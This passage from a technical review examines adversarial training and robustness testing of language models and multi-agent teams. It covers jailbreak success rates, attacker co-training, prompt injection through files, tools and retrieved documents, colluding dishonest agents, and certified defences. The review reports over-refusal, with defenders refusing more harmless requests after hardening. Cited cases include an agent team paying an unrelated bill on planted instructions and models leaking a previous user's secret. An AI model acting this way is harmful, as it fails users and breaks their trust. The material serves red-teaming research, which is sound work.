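The simplest way for a language model to resist attacks is to refuse more requests or say less. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a single defending model in alternation with attackers of two sizes. Without this training, disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 85.9 per cent of the time, and the model answered 99.2 per cent of harmless requests that looked like attacks. Training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker reduced the attack success rate to 31.7 per cent and the share of harmless requests answered to 95.6 per cent. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the rates fell to 21.2 and 88.8 per cent. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so checking only those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

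The defender in that study also earned rewards for helpful answers to harmless requests, which probably limited the damage. In AdvEvo-MARL, the defenders became more cautious when Pan and colleagues removed the group-mean baseline. Over the last 50 training steps, their replies became less informative and about 13 per cent shorter, and performance got worse late in training.

Designing for a stronger attacker had a similar effect in the *MaMa* experiments. When the attacker could rewrite three agents instead of one during the search, the quality of the personal-assistant team's normal work fell from 3.4 to 1.5 on the five-point scale, while its safety rating rose only from 4.0 to 4.2. The programming team lost 0.8 points of quality, and its safety rating fell from 4.6 to 4.0. Nöther and colleagues conclude that designing against more attackers makes systems safer, but their figures support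 this for only two of the four teams. The teams designed for more attackers may also have faced more in testing, which would make the safety ratings hard to compare.

### Cycling and weak attackers

Cycling, though easy to see in a two-by-two game, is hard to detect in a real training run. In the runs of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker's and defender's rewards rose and fell as they adapted to each other, then settled after about 500 steps. Those curves could reflect either steady progress or a defender that kept forgetting and relearning how to resist the same attacks. Replaying saved attackers from earlier in training would distinguish the two. If an old attacker succeeds more often against the current defender than against an earlier one, the defender has forgotten some of what it learned. This test needs the same kind of extra episodes as the payoff table.

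If the attacker is too weak, training stalls before either side has learned much. Bullwinkel and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like AdvEvo-MARL, it compares rewards with a group average, but its group consists of several attempts at the same request. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and provide no learning signal.

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A group of 16 then contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$. This probability is 48 per cent at $p = 0.04$, so the attacker learns nothing from about half the groups. At $p = 0.01$ it falls to 15 per cent. The defender likewise learns little from attacks it already resists.

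Resisting a clumsy attack is also easier than inventing a good one, so when both sides start untrained, the defender soon dominates. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided this by training the attacker alone first, as Pan and colleagues did with their warm-up. Without this step, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the trained defender rose from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent. Each figure averages only three runs, and the standard deviations were 5.4 and 16.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Attack success also rose on the three other safety tests, which makes a real effect more likely.

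### How attackers lose variety

An attacker can also become too specialized. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that theirs settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and they suspect this is why a set of unfamiliar jailbreaks still succeeded against the defender 24 per cent of the time. They tried two ways of keeping the attacker's wording varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other left the attacker's main strategy in place, since an attacker can vary its wording while still framing its requests in the same way.

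The reward itself makes the attacker's attempts less varied. Suppose an attacker makes 16 attempts at one request, eight with framing X and eight with framing Y. If four of the attempts with X succeed and two with Y, the average reward is 0.375. Attempts with X average 0.5 and those with Y average 0.25, so the mean advantage is positive for X and negative for Y. Training therefore makes Y rarer, even though it works a quarter of the time and a defender would need to know about it.

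Tava (2026) set out to measure this loss in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The study used a single defending model, Phi-4-mini, rather than a team, and a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters as the attacker. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier judged whether the defender's answers were harmful. Three separate runs produced 110,592 training attacks. The defender learned from pairs of answers to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it had given, and to prefer its normal answers over refusals when requests were harmless.

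Unstable training can also make an attacker repetitive, so Tava took four precautions. The program divided every attack's loss by the same constant, so that long attacks didn't get less weight per word. It skipped an update if fewer than 64 attacks carried a learning signal, and used at most 512. It raised the learning rate gradually at the start of each update, and it removed the incentive to change any word's probability beyond a limit. The attacker was rewarded only for success.

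To measure variety, Tava used a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, and calculated the cosine distance between every pair of attacks on the same request. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance for request $b$ after $u$ attacker updates, attack diversity retention is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143 over 24 updates, which gives an ADR of about 0.64. Tava decided in advance to count variety as reduced if the ADR and its whole 95 per cent confidence interval fell below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective. The table gives the results of the checks on 26 requests kept out of training. Success here means the attacker's first attempt worked against the original, untrained defender.

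| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | ADR adjusted for length, round 12 | Success, untrained attacker | Success, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.75) | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12, so a designer who checked only the early rounds would have seen no problem. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, reaching 1.41 times its starting value in one and 1.66 times in the other.

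Part of the decline in variety is due to length, since the attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length and the encoder places long texts closer together even before any training. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the measured loss from 37–39 per cent to 28–32 per cent. The adjusted intervals all lie below 1 but extend above 0.75, so the attacker lost variety, though perhaps less than a quarter of it.

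The strategies also changed. Requests placed inside a story or hypothetical situation made up 14 per cent of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63 per cent in the last three. But at the end of the first run, this strategy produced 79 per cent of successes, while at the end of the third, four strategies each produced between 17 and 32 per cent. The runs' ADRs were nearly the same because the measure compares attacks on the same request. An attacker could use one approach for each request but several overall, which would harm a defender's training less than the ADR suggests.

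Tava's study doesn't show that co-training caused the loss, because it had no run with a frozen defender for comparison. Tava also decided to stop after seeing that the intervals had fallen below 0.75, which makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The study measured the attacker's variety but not how well the finished defender coped with unfamiliar attacks. It did show that the defender failed to catch up with its own attacker, whose success rate against the current defender rose from about 4 per cent at the start to 40 per cent at the end.

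Pan and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with attack prompts becoming more diverse late in training. However, they measured how far the new prompts were from the seed prompts, not from one another. An attacker that moved to a single new strategy would score as diverse on their measure and as repetitive on Tava's, so the two findings may be compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding unfamiliar strategies, which would address the problem more directly than varying the wording. MA3C's distance rule already does something similar for small networks.

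### How stored attacks fail

Stored attacks lose value as attackers improve. Of the 624 attacks that Tava's untrained attacker wrote for the 26 test requests, only 20 succeeded, so a set frozen at that point would have taught a defender very little. In the last three updates of each run, 5,616 of 13,824 attacks succeeded, even though the defender had been training for most of the run. Saving attacks only at the end gives the designer much stronger but more repetitive attacks. Saving them from every round would avoid this trade-off, and storage costs almost nothing compared with running the models.

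A fixed dataset can also teach accidental patterns. In the consensus game, Ju and colleagues trained one stand-in on games in which the stubborn, suggestible and neutral agents always had the same seats. It predicted an agent's next move correctly 68 per cent of the time, but only 57 per cent once the agents changed seats, because it had memorized who sat where. A stand-in trained on shuffled seats scored 65 and 64 per cent on these two tests. It had learned to recognize each agent's character from its behaviour, so it had little information to use in the first round. Shuffling takes little effort, but the designer has to notice the pattern first, whereas an attacker that trains against the real team would learn from its failures not to rely on the pattern.

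Coverage is harder to fix, because the number of possible attacks grows much faster than any collection of them. A team of ten agents that all write to each other has 90 channels, so a set of 300 stored attacks could target each channel about three times. If an attack must alter two messages at once to do harm, there are 4,005 pairs of channels, and the same 300 attacks could reach at most 7.5 per cent of them, with one wording each. A learned attacker can't try every pair either, but it can concentrate on the pairs where its attacks have begun to do damage.

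## How robustness should be measured

Stored attacks that miss most of a team's channels are as much of a problem in testing as in training, because a team can pass the test while its weak points are undefended. The choice of test can also change which training method appears better. In the Hallway task with three corridors, noise training beat MA3C under random noise, but MA3C did far better against learned attackers.

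Learned test attackers may also favour a co-trained team if they come from the same procedure as the attackers it trained against, as in the MA3C study.

Fixed tests also go out of date because real attackers keep developing new methods, as Qi, Wu and colleagues argue in *DARWIN* (2026). A defence that stops every attack in a collection can still fail against someone who studies how it works and designs an attack to defeat it.

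### Four tests in order

A sensible protocol starts with the easiest test and ends with the hardest:

1. Measure clean performance, and compare it with that of a team that doesn't communicate.
2. Run the same fixed attacks on every defender, including ordinary noise and message loss.
3. Run learned attackers that no defender met in training, preferably from a different training method.
4. Freeze each finished defender and train new attackers against it, with a stated budget.

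The comparison in step 1 matters because false messages can't mislead a team that ignores its messages. Such a team would look perfectly robust in the other three tests, although it might be useless.

In step 2, the designer has to know where the attacks came from, because attacks collected against one defender make other defenders look safer than they are. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, includes 62 sequences of attacks that had each succeeded against one of three language models. When the experimenters replayed every sequence three times on each model, the attacks succeeded in 67.2 per cent of trials on the original model but in only 11.8 per cent on the other two.

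Learned attackers raise a similar problem in step 3. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studied single agents and found that the training settings that produce the strongest attackers against one defence often work badly against another. If a designer tunes an attacker on an undefended team and reuses the settings against a defended one, poor tuning can make the defence look stronger than it is. The paper tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200.

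### Retraining the attacker

The retrained-attacker test in step 4 comes closest to what a determined attacker would do. The message filter of Xue and colleagues looked much weaker after such a test, and the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues studied are an even clearer example. After training on positions from a known attack, one program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against this program, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent with 8 per cent of the computation that the defence had used.

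Co-training did not make a Go program robust to new attackers. Researchers trained the program over nine rounds against an attacker that they retrained after each round. The final program could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81 per cent of games against it using less than 5 per cent of the program's computation. The new attacker did worse when the program searched more positions before each move, so the defence had some value.

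One attacker's failure is weak evidence of robustness. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did fairly badly against the program it was training to beat. Tseng and colleagues doubt that those versions of the program were any more robust, because the last attacker beat all of them. They think the earlier attackers got stuck on poor strategies. The test should therefore use several attackers with different starting points, including some that train from scratch and some that already beat the undefended team.

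Testing several attackers and reporting the highest score tends to overstate how often the best attacker succeeds. Suppose ten attackers each have a long-run success rate of 20 per cent and are each tested on 200 cases. The highest of the ten scores will average about 24 per cent because of luck. The designer should choose the strongest attacker on one set of cases and report its score on another.

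Researchers should report each attacker's budget, including how many episodes and how much computation it gets, and whether it can see the team's rewards, messages or weights. An undefended team should face attackers with the same budget, to show how much harder the defence makes the attack. Researchers should repeat the whole procedure over several training runs of the defender, because testing one trained team, even on thousands of episodes, can't reveal differences between runs like those in Hallway.

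### Damage against budget

Measuring damage at only one attack budget can mislead, so a good test reports a curve of damage against budget. *Adaptive Adversaries* shows how much the curve can add, using 21 scenarios. In each, a single language model, the defender, does a job such as reviewing code or assessing a supplier, and an attacking model writes part of the input. A program checks whether the defender's output breaks a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

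Three models each played both attacker and defender, with five battles for every pairing and scenario, for a total of 945. The table shows what the attack success rate against each defender would have been if the test had stopped after a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
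| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked almost immune in a test that counted only the first round. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, so even the figure in the last row is not an upper limit.

More attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none of 36 when they couldn't. The attack success rate also fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent when the defender could remember earlier rounds and the attacker's instructions were unchanged.

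These attackers adapted by reading the record of the battle, without reinforcement learning. A retrained attacker might do more damage. The results also concern single models rather than teams.

### Every defender against every attacker

The same battles also form a table of every defender against every attacker. Each of the nine main cells below rests on 105 battles.

| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
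|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| Average | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Worst case | 14.3% | 15.2% | 22.9% |

Each column shows how one defender performs against different attackers, and each row shows how strong one attacker is. GPT-5.4 was the weakest attacker, and a test that used it alone would have put every defender below 7 per cent and shown no difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini as defenders.

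The average suits a designer who expects a known mixture of attackers, but it depends on which attackers are in the table. If ten more attackers did as badly against Gemini as GPT-5.4 did, Gemini's average would fall from 16.8 to 9.0 per cent without any change in Gemini, while its worst case would stay at 22.9 per cent. The worst case suits a designer who expects an attacker to look for whatever works, though it is estimated from fewer battles and tends to rise as the designer tries more attackers. When there are hundreds of attackers, averaging over the worst tenth is a reasonable compromise.

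Here the defenders rank in the same order whether they are judged by the average attacker or the worst one, but judging them by their worst scenario changes the order. GPT-5.4 failed in 13 of 15 battles in a scenario about support tickets, while neither of the other models failed more than 9 of 15 in any scenario. With only 15 battles per model in each scenario, that difference could be luck, but larger follow-up tests confirmed that the models have different weaknesses. Opus gave away a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3, while Gemini accepted faked authority over a paper's review in 26 of 60 and Opus in none.

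### Five points on 200 cases

Suppose attacks succeed on defender A in 10 per cent of 200 cases and on defender B in 15 per cent of another 200. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.033,$$

and a 95 per cent interval extends about twice as far in each direction, or 6.5 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11.5 points in A's favour to 1.5 points in B's, so the test doesn't settle which defender is better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the designer would need about 680 cases for each defender.

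Giving both defenders the same cases can make the test much more precise. Suppose 18 attacks beat both defenders, 2 beat only A and 12 beat only B. The rates are still 10 and 15 per cent, but the interval around their difference shrinks to about plus or minus 3.6 points and no longer includes zero. This is an advantage of fixed attacks, because an adaptive attacker writes different attacks for each defender. With an adaptive attacker, the designer can still give both defenders the same tasks, which recovers some of the precision.

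A score of zero needs the same caution, because a defender that resists all five attacks in a cell could still have a true failure rate as high as 43 per cent, calculated by the method used in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

### What counts as a success

Two tests can also disagree because they score the same behaviour differently. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) presents a fixed test for teams of language models, built from 238 harmful actions in five settings. On 100 runs, a rule-based scorer that looked at the agents' tool use agreed with human judgement 98 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a language model acting as judge. The language model often missed attacks that had worked in a slightly different way from the one specified, so it would make defenders look safer than they were.

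In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus fell behind GPT-5.4 when the scoring rule was broadened to search the whole output for forbidden text. Opus's failure rate rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 9.5 to 10.8 per cent. Some of the extra failures only repeated text the attacker had supplied, so the broader rule is not clearly better.

### Attacks on a debating team

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether debate makes an attack more or less harmful. In its standard set-up, five agents propose answers, read one another's answers and revise their own. Another language model, the orchestrator, then makes the final decision and carries out any actions. The benchmark has 356 tasks and 3,958 test cases.

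It covers six families of attack. Four also apply to single agents: malicious text in the user's request, in a file or email, in the documents the agents search, and in the description of a tool. The other two are groups of dishonest agents and a compromised orchestrator.

For wrong answers, the attack success rate counts only tasks that the team got right without an attack:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks right without the attack and wrong with it}}{\text{tasks right without the attack}}.$$

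Counting only answers that were correct without an attack keeps a team's ordinary mistakes out of the score. Some answers may still change by chance from one run to the next. When the dishonest agents pursued goals other than a wrong answer, between 1.9 and 3.8 per cent of the correct answers still became wrong. Comparing two runs without an attack would show how much of this change is due to chance.

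The amplification factor is the team's rate divided by a single agent's rate under the same attack. When false documents supported a wrong answer, the factor was 0.74, so the team was harder to mislead than one agent. In office, travel and banking tasks, however, debate tended to increase the harm. In one case, agents were asked to update an address, and planted text led them to an unrelated bill. Two of the five agents proposed paying it, all five agreed after one round of debate, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent read the same bill but didn't pay it.

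A ratio of failure rates doesn't show how common failures are. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent gives the same ratio as a rise from 30 to 90 per cent, and the ratio is infinite if the single agent never fails. Liu and colleagues report infinite ratios for some unauthorized actions, so the underlying rates have to appear beside the ratios.

With GPT-4o and three dishonest agents out of five, the attack changed 28.3 per cent of correct answers when the dishonest agents promoted the same wrong answer, and 11.3 per cent when each chose its own. With GPT-6 Astra, the colluding agents changed only 3.3 per cent, about the same as attacks with other goals had changed with GPT-4o. All the agents, including the dishonest ones, used the newer model, so the improvement may be partly due to weaker attackers.

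At most 3.3 per cent of the honest agents who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the colluding agents did most of their damage through the orchestrator's final decision. But these agents were only instructed to lie. The persuader that Ju and colleagues trained changed honest agents' answers far more often, though in a different debate. Resistance to instructed liars therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to trained ones.

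### Certificates

Even a test with a retrained attacker does not rule out a stronger attacker. A certificate is a proof that no attacker within a stated limit can push an agent's behaviour outside a stated range. AME, the voting defence by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, comes with such a proof.

AME combines an agent's decisions from every subset of $k$ incoming messages. If $C$ of the $N-1$ messages are false, $\binom{N-1-C}{k}$ subsets contain no false message. For example, with ten agents and $k=2$, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two of the messages are false, 21 of those pairs contain no false message.

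If the action is a number, such as a speed, the agent takes the median. The attacker can influence at most 15 of the 36 values. Even if it makes all 15 enormous, the middle of the list still consists of honest values, so the median can't leave the range that the honest pairs recommend. The proof needs honest subsets to be a majority:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For subsets of one message, this reduces to $C < (N-1)/2$, so fewer than half the messages can be false. Larger subsets allow fewer false messages. If three of nine messages are false, 6 of the 9 single messages are honest, but only 15 of the 36 pairs contain no false message.

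A choice between separate actions needs a stricter condition, because honest votes can split. If the 21 honest pairs divide 8, 7 and 6 among three directions, an attacker with 15 votes can win with a fourth. The certificate therefore applies only when the winning action has more votes than the attacker can influence:

$$\text{winning votes} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

In the example, the threshold is 15. An action with 16 votes must have the support of at least one honest pair, whatever the attacker does. The agent can count the votes at every step, so a designer can program it to act cautiously when the count is too low.

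The resulting guarantee on reward is modest. For separate actions, if both conditions hold at every step, the agent earns at least as much as in the unluckiest attack-free run in which it acts on random honest subsets. That floor may be far below its average. For numerical actions, the loss in expected return is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ limit how much the reward and the chances of each next state can differ between actions in the honest range, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that $V_{\max} = 100$. With $\epsilon_R = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, the bound allows a loss of 109, more than the agent could ever earn, so it guarantees nothing.

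AME's agents earned more reward than both undefended agents and agents trained in alternation with an attacker, even with three false messages, one more than its guarantee covered. AME did much worse in the DMAC tests, perhaps because the attacks there exceeded its limit.

### When one message is indispensable

AME relies on honest messages containing overlapping information, but the robots' messages about their distances in the corridors do not. Suppose one of nine incoming messages contains information that the others lack. Only 8 of the 36 possible pairs of messages include it, so the votes from the other 28 are the same as if it had never arrived, and the team can fail even without an attacker.

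Larger subsets don't solve this. For any $k$, the number of subsets that contain one particular message is

$$\binom{N-2}{k-1} = \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-2}{k},$$

which is also the number of votes that a single false message can influence. An action that needs the indispensable message can therefore equal the threshold but never exceed it. The vote can't tell one agent with unique knowledge from one liar, and protection against the liar means giving up the knowledge. A designer can avoid this by having several agents observe the same thing.

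Even when no single message is indispensable, smaller subsets give each decision less information, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues found that smaller subsets lowered clean performance. AME needs no extra computation in training, but each decision in the ten-agent example takes 36 passes through the network. This is little computation for a small network but a lot if the network is a language model. Using a random sample of the subsets reduces the computation, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability.

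### Certificates for small changes and for text

Randomized smoothing protects against changes up to a certain size, rather than up to a certain number of false messages. The agent makes many copies of its input, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common decision. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so a decision with a clear lead remains the most common. With two possible actions and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, an action chosen for a share $p$ of the noisy copies remains the most common under any change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

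The car at the junction had a margin of 0.5 in favour of waiting. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it would wait in 84 per cent of noisy copies. That share corresponds to one standard deviation, so the guarantee covers changes smaller than 0.5. The attack that sent the car into the junction had a budget of 1, so the guarantee did not cover it.

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023) certified the robustness of cooperative teams, but tested only teams of two and four agents. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to language-model agents. It gives a probabilistic guarantee when changes to the states that neighbouring agents report are bounded. This method suits numerical reports better than free text.

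Counting corrupted items avoids having to define a distance between sentences. *SMSR* (2026) applies the subset argument to an agent's stored memories, assuming that the attacker controls only a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve. A conversation is harder to certify. According to *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), earlier certificates against jailbreaks covered only a single turn. In a team, an honest agent that believes a false message may repeat it in the next round, so an attack that starts within the limit of $C$ messages can later exceed it.

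## Whether robustness carries over to other teams

A certificate or a retrained-attacker test applies to one team in one setting, and teams usually change. A designer may switch to a newer language model, add robots, or connect the team to partners that another company built. The attacker, the attack's strength, the task and the communication graph (who can write to whom) can also change.

Papers often confuse attack transfer, which is whether an attack built against one team also harms another, with robustness transfer, which is whether a defence built in one setting still protects a team in another. An attack that harms two teams shows that they share a weakness, but a defence that removes that weakness from one team may not remove it from the other.

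Suppose the third robot in the corridors is always the farthest from the goal, so a message filter learns to repair only that robot's reports. In a team of ten, the farthest robot may be the seventh. Subtracting 2 from its reported distance still ruins the team's timing, but the filter doesn't repair the report, so only the attack transfers to the new team.

### How far one attack travels

Ju and colleagues trained their attacker for the consensus game against agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, then used it without further training against six other models. The table gives the percentage of games in which the honest agents agreed.

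| Honest agents' model | No attacker | Attacker moving at random | Imitation-built attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (used in training) | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5 | 61.3 | 44.0 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 26.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6 | 73.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 52.7 |
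| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1 | 78.5 | 75.1 | 75.3 |

The learned attacker did more harm than any other attacker on four of the six new models. On Qwen2.5-14B, a model that was only instructed to disrupt the game did slightly more harm. Ju and colleagues call their attack ineffective on Gemma-3-12B. It lowered agreement by 19 points, but an attacker that moved at random lowered it by 16, and reinforcement learning made the attack no more harmful than imitation alone. A disruptive member still reduced agreement on Gemma, but the attacker's learned skill did not carry over.

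That skill added 18.5 points on the original model and 23.3 on Qwen2.5-32B, but only 3.6 on Qwen2.5-14B, which belongs to the same family. A team's performance without an attacker was also a poor predictor of its performance under attack. Five of the six new models agreed in at least 92 per cent of games without an attacker, but their agreement rates under attack ranged from 21 to 75 per cent.

None of this shows that Gemma is robust, because the attacker was never trained against it. A transferred attack gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

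The attack also worked on larger groups with more time to talk. With four honest agents and 20 rounds, it cut the share of games ending in agreement from 56.1 to 23.0 per cent, and with eight from 48.7 to 22.9 per cent. Giving the eight agents 50 rounds raised agreement to 55.4 per cent without the attacker and 38.4 per cent with it.

The attacker's place in the communication graph mattered more. The next table gives agreement rates for five honest agents after 20 rounds. In a star, the other agents communicate only with the agent at the centre.

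| Graph and attacker's position | No attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| Ring | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Path, in the middle | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Path, at one end | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Star, at the centre | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| Star, at the edge | 80.4 | 88.1 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that the attack has a smaller effect when the attacker reaches only two agents, as in the ring. The drop is smaller in percentage points, but the attack removed 84 per cent of the ring's agreements and 54 per cent of those in the fully connected group. They also found the attack ineffective when the attacker had a single connection. Only the star is informative here, because the team on the path almost never agreed even without the attack. With the attacker at the edge of the star, the only agent that heard it was the stubborn centre, which gave the others a steady point to gather around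 and may explain the result.

Ju and colleagues tested their debate attack on four unfamiliar question sets, covering common misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine. It lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points, compared with 44 on the original set. It also kept 89 and 94 per cent of its effect under two rewordings of the honest agents' instructions. But the honest agents ran on the same model throughout, so these results concern new tasks for the same team. Training on particular questions can still matter. On the questions P-RL had trained for, it was about as effective as the newer persuader, but it was less effective everywhere else.

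### Whether a defence still holds

The hardened debaters resisted a second attacker, but Ju and colleagues tested them with one model and one set of questions, and all three honest agents had the same training. The attack also worked on other models and questions, but that doesn't show that the defence would work there.

Changing only the attacker is the mildest test. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies language models that must protect a user's interests, including private information, when dealing with another agent. Two models were trained against one opponent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and then tested against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was new to both. They kept 86.5 and 82.5 per cent of the reduction in leaks that training had achieved. This is encouraging, but the new opponent was not trained against them.

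Yuan and colleagues varied the strength of the attack. They trained teams on the StarCraft map with one scout and two fighters under a budget of 10, then tested them against learned attackers with budgets from 5 to 80. In the smaller version of Gold Panner, they trained with a budget of 2 and tested with budgets from 1 to 8. Every training method did worse as the budget grew. On the StarCraft map, MA3C had the highest win rate at every budget.

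Yuan and colleagues also gave the teams more training under much stronger attacks, raising the budget from 1 to 5 in Hallway 4-5-9 and from 2 to 15 in Gold Panner. A team that had already trained with MA3C adapted better than one that started from scratch or one that had trained only without attacks. They plot these results without giving numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Only the attacks became stronger and the tasks stayed the same, although they describe the outcome as transfer to new tasks.

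The Hallway result also needs a comparison with a team that ignores its messages, because a team may learn to rely on them less. If the messages are plain positions, a budget of 5 means that a received 4 could stand for any position from 0 to 9, which covers every corridor, so a team can hardly learn to read them better.

A defence can fail on a different task even without an attacker. AME's voting requires honest messages that overlap, but success in Gold Panner depends on what one agent sees. Yuan and colleagues found that, without an attack, AME teams succeeded in 23 per cent of runs with four regions and in none with nine, compared with 88 and 82 per cent for undefended teams.

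Message filters for language-model teams seem portable because a designer can attach them to any team. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for G-Safeguard, a filter that gives each agent a risk score based on who wrote what to whom. The table shows how often a filter gave a higher score to a randomly chosen unsafe case than to a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. In the first three collections, the agents behaved unsafely during their work or under injected instructions. The last two contain planted attackers.

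| Filter | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo | MA-CSQA | PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained elsewhere | 51.2 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 33.1 | 28.7 |
| G-Safeguard, retrained on each collection | 69.5 | 81.0 | 67.6 | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| BlindGuard | 45.6 | 27.8 | 58.4 | 78.8 | 59.2 |

Retraining the same network on local records raised every score, so the filter's design was not the main problem. On PoisonRAG, the filter trained elsewhere ranked harmless agents as riskier than attackers 71 per cent of the time. The patterns it had learned to associate with attackers were apparently more common among harmless agents there.

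BlindGuard trains without labelled attacks, which should make it less dependent on known ones. *BlindGuard* (2025) reports that it remained effective with other language models, in four communication graphs, and in teams of 20 and 50 agents. It also outperformed G-Safeguard on a type of attack that G-Safeguard had not trained on. In the later comparison, it did well on MA-CSQA, where the planted attackers resemble those in BlindGuard's own tests, but did worse than guessing on two of the other collections. A filter can therefore carry over to larger teams and new graphs and still fail when the kind of harm changes.

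Yu, Jiang and colleagues propose that several organizations train one filter together, each on its own records, and share only the updates to the network. A filter trained this way across four domains came within 3 points of one trained on the pooled records. Filters trained on a single domain failed on the others.

A designer may want to reuse the training method and train each new team afresh. When Yuan and colleagues applied MA3C to teams with two other ways of communicating, it did better than the other training methods. But in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a method that had worked on Qwen2.5 models failed on Olmo3 7B in all three runs, with the model's output becoming malformed after about 400 steps. The researchers had kept the settings chosen for Qwen, so tuning them for Olmo might have fixed the problem.

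### Hardened agents among unfamiliar partners

None of the studies cited here puts hardened agents in a team with unhardened ones and then attacks it. Opinion models give some idea of what might happen. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses one by the sociologists Friedkin and Johnsen, which closely matched the behaviour of language-model teams in its experiments. Agent $i$ starts with opinion $x_i(0)$ and updates it by

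$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\,x_i(0) + (1-s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $s_i$ is its stubbornness and the weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1, are its trust in the others.

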